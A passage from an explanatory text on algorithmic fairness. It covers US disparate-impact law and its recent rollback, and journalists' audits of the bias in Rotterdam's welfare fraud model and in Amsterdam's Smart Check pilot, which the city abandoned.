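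A designer may also discriminate deliberately and use a technical choice to hide it, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. A manager who wanted fewer Black patients in the programme would leave obvious evidence by adding race as an input with a negative weight. Choosing cost as the target would have a similar effect, and the manager could defend it as the industry standard. Other ways to mask discrimination include training on a skewed selection of past cases and choosing inputs that separate the groups.

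Masking of this kind is harder to find in a model than a hidden aim trained into it, because a designer who chose cost innocently would have produced the same model. Only evidence about the people involved, such as emails or test results they suppressed, could show whether the choice was innocent. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, an earlier paper by Barocas, explains why this worries civil rights advocates. Anti-discrimination laws often restrict access to information about group membership or ban its explicit use, and a firm can get around both by inferring membership from other data. Still, masking should not be the default explanation, because much of the disparate impact from such systems is unintentional, as Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*.

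### Intent and effect in US law

US law separates disparate treatment, which concerns intent, from disparate impact, which concerns effect. In a disparate treatment case, the person suing must prove that the decision maker acted because of race or another protected characteristic. The Supreme Court set out this distinction in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). The state gave veterans preference for government jobs, which mostly benefited men. The court upheld the preference because lawmakers had adopted it despite its effect on women, not because of that effect. Under this standard, masking is illegal but hard to prove, while tolerating a known side effect is usually not intentional discrimination. Courts can infer intent from circumstantial evidence, such as an unexplained departure from normal procedure or a very large disparity.

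A disparate impact case does not require proof of motive. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, the worker first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve its needs. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision on housing, a statistical disparity is not enough unless the policy caused it (Xiang, 2022).

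The hospital study contains the kind of evidence these steps would require. Its analysis of costs identifies the cause of the disparity, and the model trained on chronic conditions is a possible alternative to the score. But a case based on selection rates alone would have failed at the first step, because the score selected Black patients more often. Showing the disparity required comparing equally sick patients, which required access to medical records.

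### Enforcement in 2026

Title VI of the same act prohibits race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. The National Law Review explains that private individuals have not been able to sue under the Title VI regulations on disparate impact since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so only federal agencies could enforce them. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make all disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281).

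The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same on 11 June 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose rules matter most to hospitals, followed on 23 July. HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to balance their numbers by race. HHS issued the rule without inviting public comment, according to LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people. The Education Department also dropped its disparate impact rule in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. A critique published by the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, called the Justice Department's rule a gross misrepresentation of the law.

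Under Title VI, a federal complaint about a score like this one would now have to show that someone chose cost because of its effect on Black patients. Statistics can still serve as evidence of that intent. HHS still considers disparities when it investigates intent, and Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025), in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?*, expect the Justice Department to infer intent from unequal outcomes. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the attorney general's July 2025 guidance recommended checking the racial impact of neutral criteria. A hospital therefore still has a legal reason to run the comparison that Obermeyer and colleagues ran.

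Hospitals also have duties under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* describes a 2024 rule clarifying that these duties cover AI and clinical algorithms. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's gender identity provisions, according to an HHS notice (2026), but that ruling did not concern race or algorithms. But section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so it is uncertain whether an unequal effect alone would still violate section 1557.

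People can still bring disparate-impact claims in other areas of law. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) reports that in September 2025 the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges. But workers can still sue their employers without the agency's help, because Congress wrote the standard into Title VII in 1991. Disparate-impact claims also remain possible under the Fair Housing Act.

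States can apply their own laws. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes July 2024 guidance on underwriting and pricing. An insurer that finds its system disproportionately affects a demographic group must look for a less biased alternative. These state protections may not be secure either, because the 2025 executive order also told the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact, and to act against them if it does, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

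## Rotterdam: journalists open a welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file, the code and training data, and worked with the magazine WIRED to find out how the model scored people. The journalists could run the model themselves, on real or invented people, whereas ProPublica had only the scores that COMPAS had already given. But the city withheld the results of its investigations, so the journalists could not work out how often the model was wrong about each group.

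### From a caseworker's notes to a score

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model with the city, which took over in 2018 and trained a new version each year. The version used in 2020 and 2021 had 315 inputs, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*. The inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch, and the length of the person's current or last relationship.

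WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes how 54 of the model's inputs came from caseworkers' impressions, such as how well someone could persuade others. The software turned caseworkers' general comments into a 1 if they had written anything and a 0 if they had not. A note that a man "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note saying the opposite. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes fed a risk score.

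The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree takes a person through up to nine yes-or-no questions, with each answer determining the next question, and ends in a number. A single tree predicts poorly. In gradient boosting, the method Rotterdam used, a program builds one tree, finds where its predictions differ from the recorded outcomes, and builds the next tree to correct those errors, repeating this hundreds of times. To score someone, the software adds the numbers from all the trees and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. If three trees gave a woman 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the total would be 0.4, and the usual conversion, 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.4</sup>), would give a score of about 0.60.

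Anyone can follow one of these trees, but not the sum of 500. A tree may sort women by data about their children and men by their Dutch language skills. The same fact can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's, so no table could list a fixed number of points for each input.

The city ranked all recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. In a typical year officials investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people, and could skip anyone they had checked recently. Some people only had to show bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. An official always made the final decision about the benefit, but the investigation itself could do harm. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes Imane, a Moroccan-born mother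 of two whose health suffered under repeated investigations, which showed that she had done nothing wrong.

### How the journalists got inside

Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city also provided the list of inputs, its own evaluations and its data scientists' handbook, and it released the model file when court action seemed possible.

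The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts showing how the values of each input were distributed. The charts came as a web page, and the journalists found the records behind them in the page's source code. The records covered 12,707 people the city had investigated, but did not include their names or postcodes. The city confirmed its mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. They took legal advice and decided to keep the records until they had published, because they considered the analysis in the public interest.

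| Material | What the journalists could check with it |
|---|---|
| List of inputs | Whether the model used sensitive facts or likely proxies |
| Source code | How the city prepared the data and which tests it had written |
| Model file | What score any real or invented person would get |
| Training data | Whom the model had learned from, and how real groups scored |
| Results of investigations (withheld) | How often flags were right, for each group |

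The list of inputs doesn't by itself show how each one affected scores. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, reproduce part of a version that the city published in 2021, with the relative importance of each input. Age scores 100, the time since someone became subject to a language requirement 15.15, and being a woman 9.90. They conclude that the city considered migrant women who became mothers young to be the most likely to commit fraud, but these figures only measure how much the trees relied on each input. Finding out whether an input raised or lowered scores requires running the model.

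Few outsiders get that much access. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American nonprofit, obtained government contracts for another fraud detection product. The contracts called for validation tests, but when the centre asked for the results, agencies resisted or called them confidential. Meta's advertisement library also raises the question of how much access an auditor needs.

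### Comparing groups, then changing one trait

The journalists first scored the real records and compared groups. They set the threshold so that 10% of all the records were above it, as the city did in its own code. If 17% of parents are above that threshold, parents are over-represented by a factor of 1.7. Like demographic parity, this measure compares selection rates, so it shows how often real parents are selected but not why. They may score higher because they have children, or because they differ from other recipients in age or relationship history.

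For the second test, the journalists made two copies of every record. They changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, left all the other fields alone, and scored both copies. The model passes this test if

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c),

where d = 1 means that the model rates someone high risk, G is the person's group, and C stands for all the other characteristics. Because the two versions of a person differ only in gender, gender must have caused any difference between their scores.

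| Trait | Comparing real groups | Changing the trait in copied records |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women's average score 0.01 higher | Women's average score almost 0.02 higher; women 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Parenthood | Parents over-represented by a factor of 1.7 | Parents of one child over-represented by a factor of 1.09 |
| Dutch language requirement not passed | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
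| Poor Dutch on all the proficiency inputs | Not reported | About 2.2 times as likely |

Having a child explains only a small part of why parents scored so high. Most of the gap came from other traits common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. With gender, women's other traits tended to lower their scores relative to men's, which hid part of the effect of being a woman. The journalists also ran both tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones. In those records, men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged, yet changing a man to a woman still clearly raised the score. An auditor who only compared groups would have missed that the model penalised women.

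Youth raised scores more than gender or parenthood did. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

### When traits travel together

Changing one trait can produce a person who could not exist, such as a parent with no children. To avoid this, the journalists identified more than 130 links between inputs and changed linked inputs together. They could not remove every odd combination, such as a person over 60 with a small child. The model may have had no similar cases to learn from, so its scores for such people are weak evidence of how it treats real people.

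The test can also understate an effect. About 20 inputs concerned language, so if a tester changes only whether a man has passed his Dutch requirement, the other language inputs still describe someone who speaks little Dutch. The journalists therefore also changed the proficiency inputs together, and found a larger effect.

But it is hard to decide which other inputs to change. Caseworkers often judged that people who had not passed the requirement were unlikely to find a job soon, and that judgment was also an input. If testers leave it unchanged, they may miss one way in which poor Dutch raises the score, but changing it assumes that the person's Dutch caused the caseworker's pessimism. The model file can't show whether that assumption is right, because it depends on how caseworkers made their judgments.

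The model had no input for ethnic origin, so the journalists could not test the effect of origin by changing it. Such a test would find no effect however badly migrants fared. Removing an input creates the same problem. According to van Schie and colleagues, the city removed gender in 2021 but kept the age at which a mother had her first child, which can still help a model identify mothers.

### Sara and Yusef

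The journalists also combined traits into profiles. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed him step by step into "Sara", a single mother. On this list of 30,000, a higher number means a higher risk, and anyone ranked above 27,000 could expect an investigation.

| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 16,815 |
| Is a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
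| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

None of these changes alone would have put the man in the top tenth. "Yusef", a migrant, reached it through different changes. Speaking Arabic but not Dutch moved him up 3,396 places, sharing a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood moved him up 5,245, and having a caseworker who doubted he would find work moved him up 3,290.

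The ranks are estimates because the city did not release its real list, so the journalists generated 30,000 scores from the average and spread that the city gave them. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes, because the trees combine traits. Sara and Yusef are not typical recipients, because the journalists built their profiles partly from traits they already knew to raise scores.

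The journalists also ran the test on everyone in the training data, so the result did not depend on one starting person. When they changed every record to describe a migrant mother, more than 26% of the records were above the threshold, over five times as many as when they changed every record to describe a single Dutch man.

### How well the model predicted

According to internal documents, the model was only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks had found a breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that found a breach, about 32 of every 100 flagged people had broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

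That is probably too harsh, at least for the first version. The municipality's own project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), describes a careful trial. Investigators checked 151 of the 1,000 highest-scoring people and 101 people chosen at random, without knowing who was in which group.

| Result | High scores | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |
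| Benefit ended or money reclaimed | 40.4% | 30.7% |

The difference in ended benefits is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), so the model had some ability to predict them. The difference in the overall result, the city's criterion for success, could well be due to chance (p = 0.13). The city declared the trial successful anyway and estimated that wider use could save about €2 million a year. Investigators had found nothing to end or reclaim for 90 of the 151 high scorers.

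High scorers were also more likely to have left welfare for a job or a course before the investigations began (8%, compared with 3% of the random group). The project team suspected that the model was partly picking out people who were about to leave welfare without any investigation.

The city's code included a script to test whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth. The data scientists' handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it was never used. Officials told WIRED that they had run similar tests and found some groups over-represented. Yet in 2021 Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for welfare, insisted there was "no bias in both the input and output" of the model.

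### Learning from past investigations

The model's label came from earlier investigations, with a case counted as unlawful if the city had reclaimed money or had ended or adjusted the benefit as a result. The project team had considered predicting deliberate fraud, but the records often could not prove intent. The label therefore did not distinguish people who had misunderstood a form from people who had hidden a second income. According to the city, many breaches occur because recipients must promptly report even small changes in their lives, through a process that many of them do not understand.

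This may be one reason poor Dutch raised the score. People who struggle with official letters may make more mistakes, and the model would then learn to associate their language with what the city called fraud. Nationally, 51% of people on municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background and 9% a Western one, so in this population language is a fairly strong proxy for origin. According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, selecting people as high risk based on language is indirect discrimination by origin. The city later agreed that its language inputs were an unacceptable proxy, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly.

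The way the city had chosen people to investigate could distort the label further. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women receive too much money. The city investigates 100 men at random and finds 20 cases. It investigates 100 women because of tips from neighbours, which are right half the time, and finds 50. A model trained on these 200 records will rate women as two and a half times as risky as men, even if every investigator was fair. Every recorded result is correct, but the women investigated were more likely to be overpaid than women in general. In the COMPAS example, the error came instead from police recording too few of the offences in one neighbourhood.

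Rotterdam's training data did mix such methods. Gemeente Rotterdam acknowledged in 2018 that nearly all its ordinary investigations had begun with a signal such as a tip. It had also run campaigns against particular groups, including checks on almost 4,000 men who lived alone. As a result, about half the people in the training data had broken a rule. Age was the model's most important input, but the data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880.

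Records of investigations can also reveal their outcome. An early version of the model rated people living outside Rotterdam, in Breda or Suriname for example, as much more likely to be breaking the rules. The city would never have granted them a benefit if it had known where they lived. Investigators had most likely discovered the real address and entered it in the file. The project team noticed this and reconstructed what the city had known about each person before the investigation started.

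Caseworkers' impressions were another source of bias. People with weak Dutch were less likely to have a comment in fields such as "attitude", perhaps because their conversations with caseworkers were shorter. For the Yusef profile, leaving the field blank slightly raised the risk score.

### What the journalists could not show

The journalists did not have the results of the investigations, so they could not calculate a false positive rate or a false discovery rate for any group. Selection rates alone don't show whether young people or parents broke the rules more often than others. Even the investigation results would not have allowed a fair comparison, since they came from the same uneven mix of tips and campaigns. A fair comparison would need results for people the city had chosen at random.

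The people in the training data also differed from ordinary recipients and tended to score higher, so the journalists' threshold was higher than the one the city would have reached by ranking everyone on welfare. With an estimate of the city's real threshold, nearly half the records in the migrant mother test would have counted as high risk, instead of 26%.

Their results also apply to only one version of the model. In the 2017 trial, 44% of the high scorers were women, compared with 53% of all recipients. The 2020 model raised women's scores. About 70% of the inputs stayed the same between the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions, but an audit of the first version could have missed the last version's penalty for women.

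### The auditors' warning and the city's response

The city had heard much of this before the journalists published in March 2023. In April 2021 its Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), which independently examines the city's policies and spending, warned that using low literacy as an input could bias the results. Its report, *gekleurde technologie*, also found that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and that recipients could not properly see what part the model had played in the decision to call them in. The city accepted all six recommendations and suspended the model later that year.

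Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found similar bias, and that it had changed the selection of inputs four times without removing the bias. It then began work on a replacement. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023) set out a plan to train the new model only on investigations of randomly chosen people, with a method that could explain each person's score. Random selection would have removed the distortion from tips and campaigns, but it would not have separated mistakes from fraud, so a model could still have learned to flag people with poor Dutch.

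The city abandoned the replacement because it could not rule out bias related to origin, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*. The same entry states that the old model did not process age or health, but the city's own list of inputs puts age first and includes psychological problems.

People disagree about whether a city may use age at all. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) gives the advice of an independent committee, which accepted age and missed appointments but rejected gender, neighbourhood, low literacy, number of children and caseworkers' views of a person's assertiveness. The committee also considered boosted trees too complex to explain to the people they select. It advised cities to keep investigating some people at random so that a model's own selections do not keep reinforcing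 its predictions. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer and more explainable model for the same kind of decision.

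## Amsterdam: an inspectable model that did not work

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that scored new welfare applications to pick out those an investigator should examine. The city wanted to avoid the harm that earlier Dutch systems had done. In the worst of those cases, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud. Amsterdam chose a type of model that people can read, left out inputs such as gender and nationality, and tested the model for bias before any score could affect an applicant. But in a live pilot in 2023, Smart Check wrongly flagged some groups more often than others and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding problem applications. The city then abandoned it.

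### What the city wanted from it

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. Her payments may be delayed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

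Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and still find more applications with errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people from falling into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

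The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", using labels from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes 15 inputs, none of which was a trait protected by discrimination law. They included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers also avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes.

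The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists three human steps after a flag. One employee checked whether the application deserved an investigation, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

### How the model adds up a score

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate graph for each input. Each graph shows how many points every possible value of that input adds or subtracts. For 15 inputs, the total is

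total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

where b is a starting value that is the same for everyone, and f₁(x₁) is the number of points the first graph gives for the applicant's value of the first input. The same conversion as in Rotterdam's model turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.56 requires a total above 0.24.

Like Rotterdam's model, an explainable boosting machine uses gradient boosting. But each of its decision trees uses only one input, so a program can merge all the trees for each input into a single graph. Some versions add graphs for pairs of inputs, which people can also read.

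Here is an invented applicant with invented points:

| Part of the total | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.30 |
| Received a benefit before | +0.35 |
| Has €200 in savings | −0.05 |
| Has four addresses on file | +0.50 |
| The other 12 inputs | 0 |
| Total | 0.50 |

Her score is 0.62, so the model flags her. If her addresses had added nothing, her total would have been 0 and her score 0.50, below the threshold. A letter containing this table would be a faithful explanation, because the model calculated her score by adding up these numbers. Rotterdam could not have written such a letter, because the decision trees in its model combined inputs.

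But the graphs don't show why people with many addresses had more problems in past cases, or which groups move house most often. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), written for its own data scientists, warns that when designers remove a sensitive input, other inputs often act as proxies for it. To find out whether this had happened, the city had to compare flags with investigation results for each group.

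### Conflicting verdicts on the first model

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the cases it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
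| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by every measure in the table except the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants.

The table also implies a base rate for each group. The people wrongly flagged are the same in the last two rows, but the false positive rate divides them by the applicants who did not need investigating, and the last row divides them by everyone. Dividing the last row by the one above it therefore gives the share of the group that did not need investigating:

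- Non-Dutch applicants: 17.68 / 43.88 = 0.403, so the base rate is about 60%
- Dutch applicants: 13.70 / 25.86 = 0.530, so the base rate is about 47%

An imperfect model cannot equalise all these measures when the base rates are this far apart, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. The base rates are themselves uncertain, because they depend on what the city's staff considered worth investigating, a judgment the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation.

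### Why the city counted the whole group

Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. The handbook explains this measure as the chance that the model will wrongly flag someone, given only the person's group. It recommends looking at false positives when an intervention can hurt people, and at people the system missed when the intervention helps them. Amsterdam saw an unfounded investigation as a burden and wanted every group to bear it equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because that rate measures how efficiently the model predicts and reveals little about the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

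The city's measure is also practical, because an auditor can calculate it from the size of each group and the results for the people flagged, without the extra investigations that a false positive rate requires.

The drawback of treating groups equally is that their honest members can still be treated unequally. If the city had lowered the share of the non-Dutch group wrongly flagged to 13.70%, to match the Dutch share, and the base rates had stayed the same, an honest non-Dutch applicant would have had a 13.70 / 40.3 = 34% chance of a wrong flag, compared with 26% for an honest Dutch applicant. To lower that 34% chance to 26%, the city would have had to wrongly flag only about 10% of the non-Dutch group. The choice between these goals depends on whether the city owes fairness to groups as a whole or to each honest applicant.

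The law does not clearly settle the choice either. The Dutch report *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) finds that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures match the legal test for discrimination.

### Reweighting the past cases

By the city's chosen measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

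The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Both the model and the caseworkers were therefore biased, in roughly opposite directions.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, which means that it made some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western cases, and investigators found problems in 40 of the first group and 60 of the second. Overall, half the cases had problems. The standard method gives each case a weight that makes both groups match this overall figure:

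| | Problem found | Weight | No problem found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 | 1.25 | 60 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 60 | 0.83 | 40 | 1.25 |

With these weights, each of the four sets of cases counts as 50, so nationality no longer helps to predict the label. An input that was useful mainly as a proxy for nationality then loses that usefulness, and its graph becomes flatter. The model never receives anyone's nationality, but the designers need to know it to set the weights.

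In testing, the correction worked. Lighthouse Reports confirmed that the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

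Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting could also hide bias against people who belong to two groups at once. For example, imagine 100 people in each of four groups, with these numbers wrongly flagged:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Non-migrants | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The model wrongly flags migrant women twice as often as migrant men, even though comparing all migrants with non-migrants, or all women with all men, shows no difference. An auditor can check such combinations of traits, but each added trait leaves fewer people in each group and makes the results less certain.

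### The 2023 pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias reversed, making the model more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the number mostly rose, and the chance of finding an application that deserved one hardly changed.

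The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports based its account on detailed counts from the pilot, so it is the stronger evidence on performance. But the pilot was a weak test because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. A fairer comparison would have assigned applications at random to the model or a caseworker, and had investigators check both sets without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them.

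The city had better grounds for calling the bias analysis inconclusive. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, or women 22% more often than men. With an unbiased model, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about one in 13 such pilots. The city therefore could not tell whether Smart Check discriminated against women.

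Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

### What may have gone wrong

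The past cases used to train the model differed greatly from the applications it later scored. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. Rotterdam's training data had a similar imbalance. The handbook had warned that selecting a sample that does not reflect the real population can produce a biased model.

The imbalance distorts the meaning of a score. If half the training cases are positive, the starting odds are even. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27, so the evidence in the applicant's file multiplied the starting odds by 1.27. If only 7% of real applications deserve an investigation, the starting odds are 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075, and the same evidence raises them to 0.096, a probability of about 9%. The city would be investigating people at the threshold as if their applications probably had a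 problem, when about 10 out of 11 did not.

This calculation assumes that the inputs relate to problems in the same way in both sets of cases, and that caseworkers flagged about the right number of people. It still shows how a model can flag too many people even if its graphs are correct. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low, and that the city could easily have raised it. Under the assumptions above, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only people with a real probability of at least 56%, but it would then have missed more of the applications with problems.

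The threshold does not readily explain why the bias reversed. The correction for nationality may have been too strong for the people who applied in 2023. If non-Western applicants had fewer problems relative to others that year than in the city's test data, the same weights would have tilted the model against Dutch applicants. But the city did not reweight by gender, so this would explain the reversal between men and women only if gender and nationality were linked among applicants. Chance may also have contributed.

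The earlier tests may also have been misleading. The base rates of 60% and 47% in the first model's figures are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged. Either caseworkers overlooked most problem applications, or the tested cases were not representative of applicants. If they were not representative, a correction that worked on them might fail on ordinary applications.

The pilot compared Smart Check with caseworkers' past results, not with a more complex model, so the failure does not show that readable models predict worse than opaque ones. It is also not evidence against Cynthia Rudin's argument that simple models often do as well in high-stakes decisions. An opaque model trained on the same 3,400 cases would have learned from the same labels and the same imbalance.

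### Checking the results without personal data

Lighthouse Reports requested the city's documents, code and data in 2023, and the city quickly sent its code and technical documentation. It also shared several versions of the model, so the journalists could score an invented applicant. But European data protection law prevented the city from sharing records of real people. Without those records, the journalists could not tell how often the model had been wrong.

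Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how journalists wrote the tests and sent the code to the city, whose staff ran it on the real records and returned only totals. These showed how many people in each group the model correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly passed over or missed. The city supplied them for eight ways of dividing applicants, including by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. The totals covered the training data, the test on earlier applications and the pilot, with the model before and after reweighting.

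Those four counts are enough to calculate every error rate in this section, so the journalists were not limited to the city's preferred measure. They found the growing gap for parents, which the city had not looked for. Unlike in Rotterdam, they had the results of the investigations, but they never saw the records.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that the city tested its own model, so it could have changed or invented the totals. The journalists saw no sign of this, and the totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same, so poor record-keeping is a more likely reason than tampering. A cryptographic commitment to the data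 and the model, like the one proposed for the US visa lottery, would have let the journalists check that the city had used the same files each time.

The journalists also had only totals, so they could not group the applicants differently. Counts for women and counts for non-Dutch applicants don't show how the model treated non-Dutch women, so the journalists could not answer de Zwart's objection. Lighthouse Reports had the same problem in Sweden, where the social insurance agency split its data by only one trait at a time, as *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains. The Swedish agency also refused to disclose its code or the model's inputs. In Amsterdam the journalists could at least have asked for another split, but each request took time and depended on the city's goodwill.

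Even so, Amsterdam's openness was unusual. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that the Dutch government did not know whether many of its AI systems worked as intended. The 70 organisations it examined reported 433 systems, of which only 5% appeared in the public register. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a working public employment system, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public systems are still comparatively rare.

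### Is proven reliability enough?

People could inspect Smart Check, but it did not work well. Philosophers disagree about the reverse case, a system that has proved reliable although nobody can follow how it produces its results.

Some medical ethicists would accept such a system. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials showed that these drugs helped. Doctors have also done harm by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because of a convincing theory of how cancer returns, until trials proved the theory wrong. On this view, careful testing matters more than an explanation, and preferring a readable but less accurate system leads to more deaths.

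Amsterdam's experience supports the emphasis on testing. Experts, officials and journalists could all read the model, but its poor performance became clear only when the city used it on real applications. The pilot had no control group, so it did not meet the demanding standard of proof that the comparison with medicine implies.

The comparison with drugs is weak in other respects. A drug trial can measure whether patients survive, while Smart Check's test depended on the opinions of the city's own investigators. A drug that works one year will usually work the next, but Smart Check passed its test on earlier applications and failed on those from 2023, so an operator would have to keep proving that such a system was reliable as the applicants changed. Patients take a drug for their own good and can usually refuse it, whereas welfare applicants can refuse the score only by giving up the benefit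 they need.

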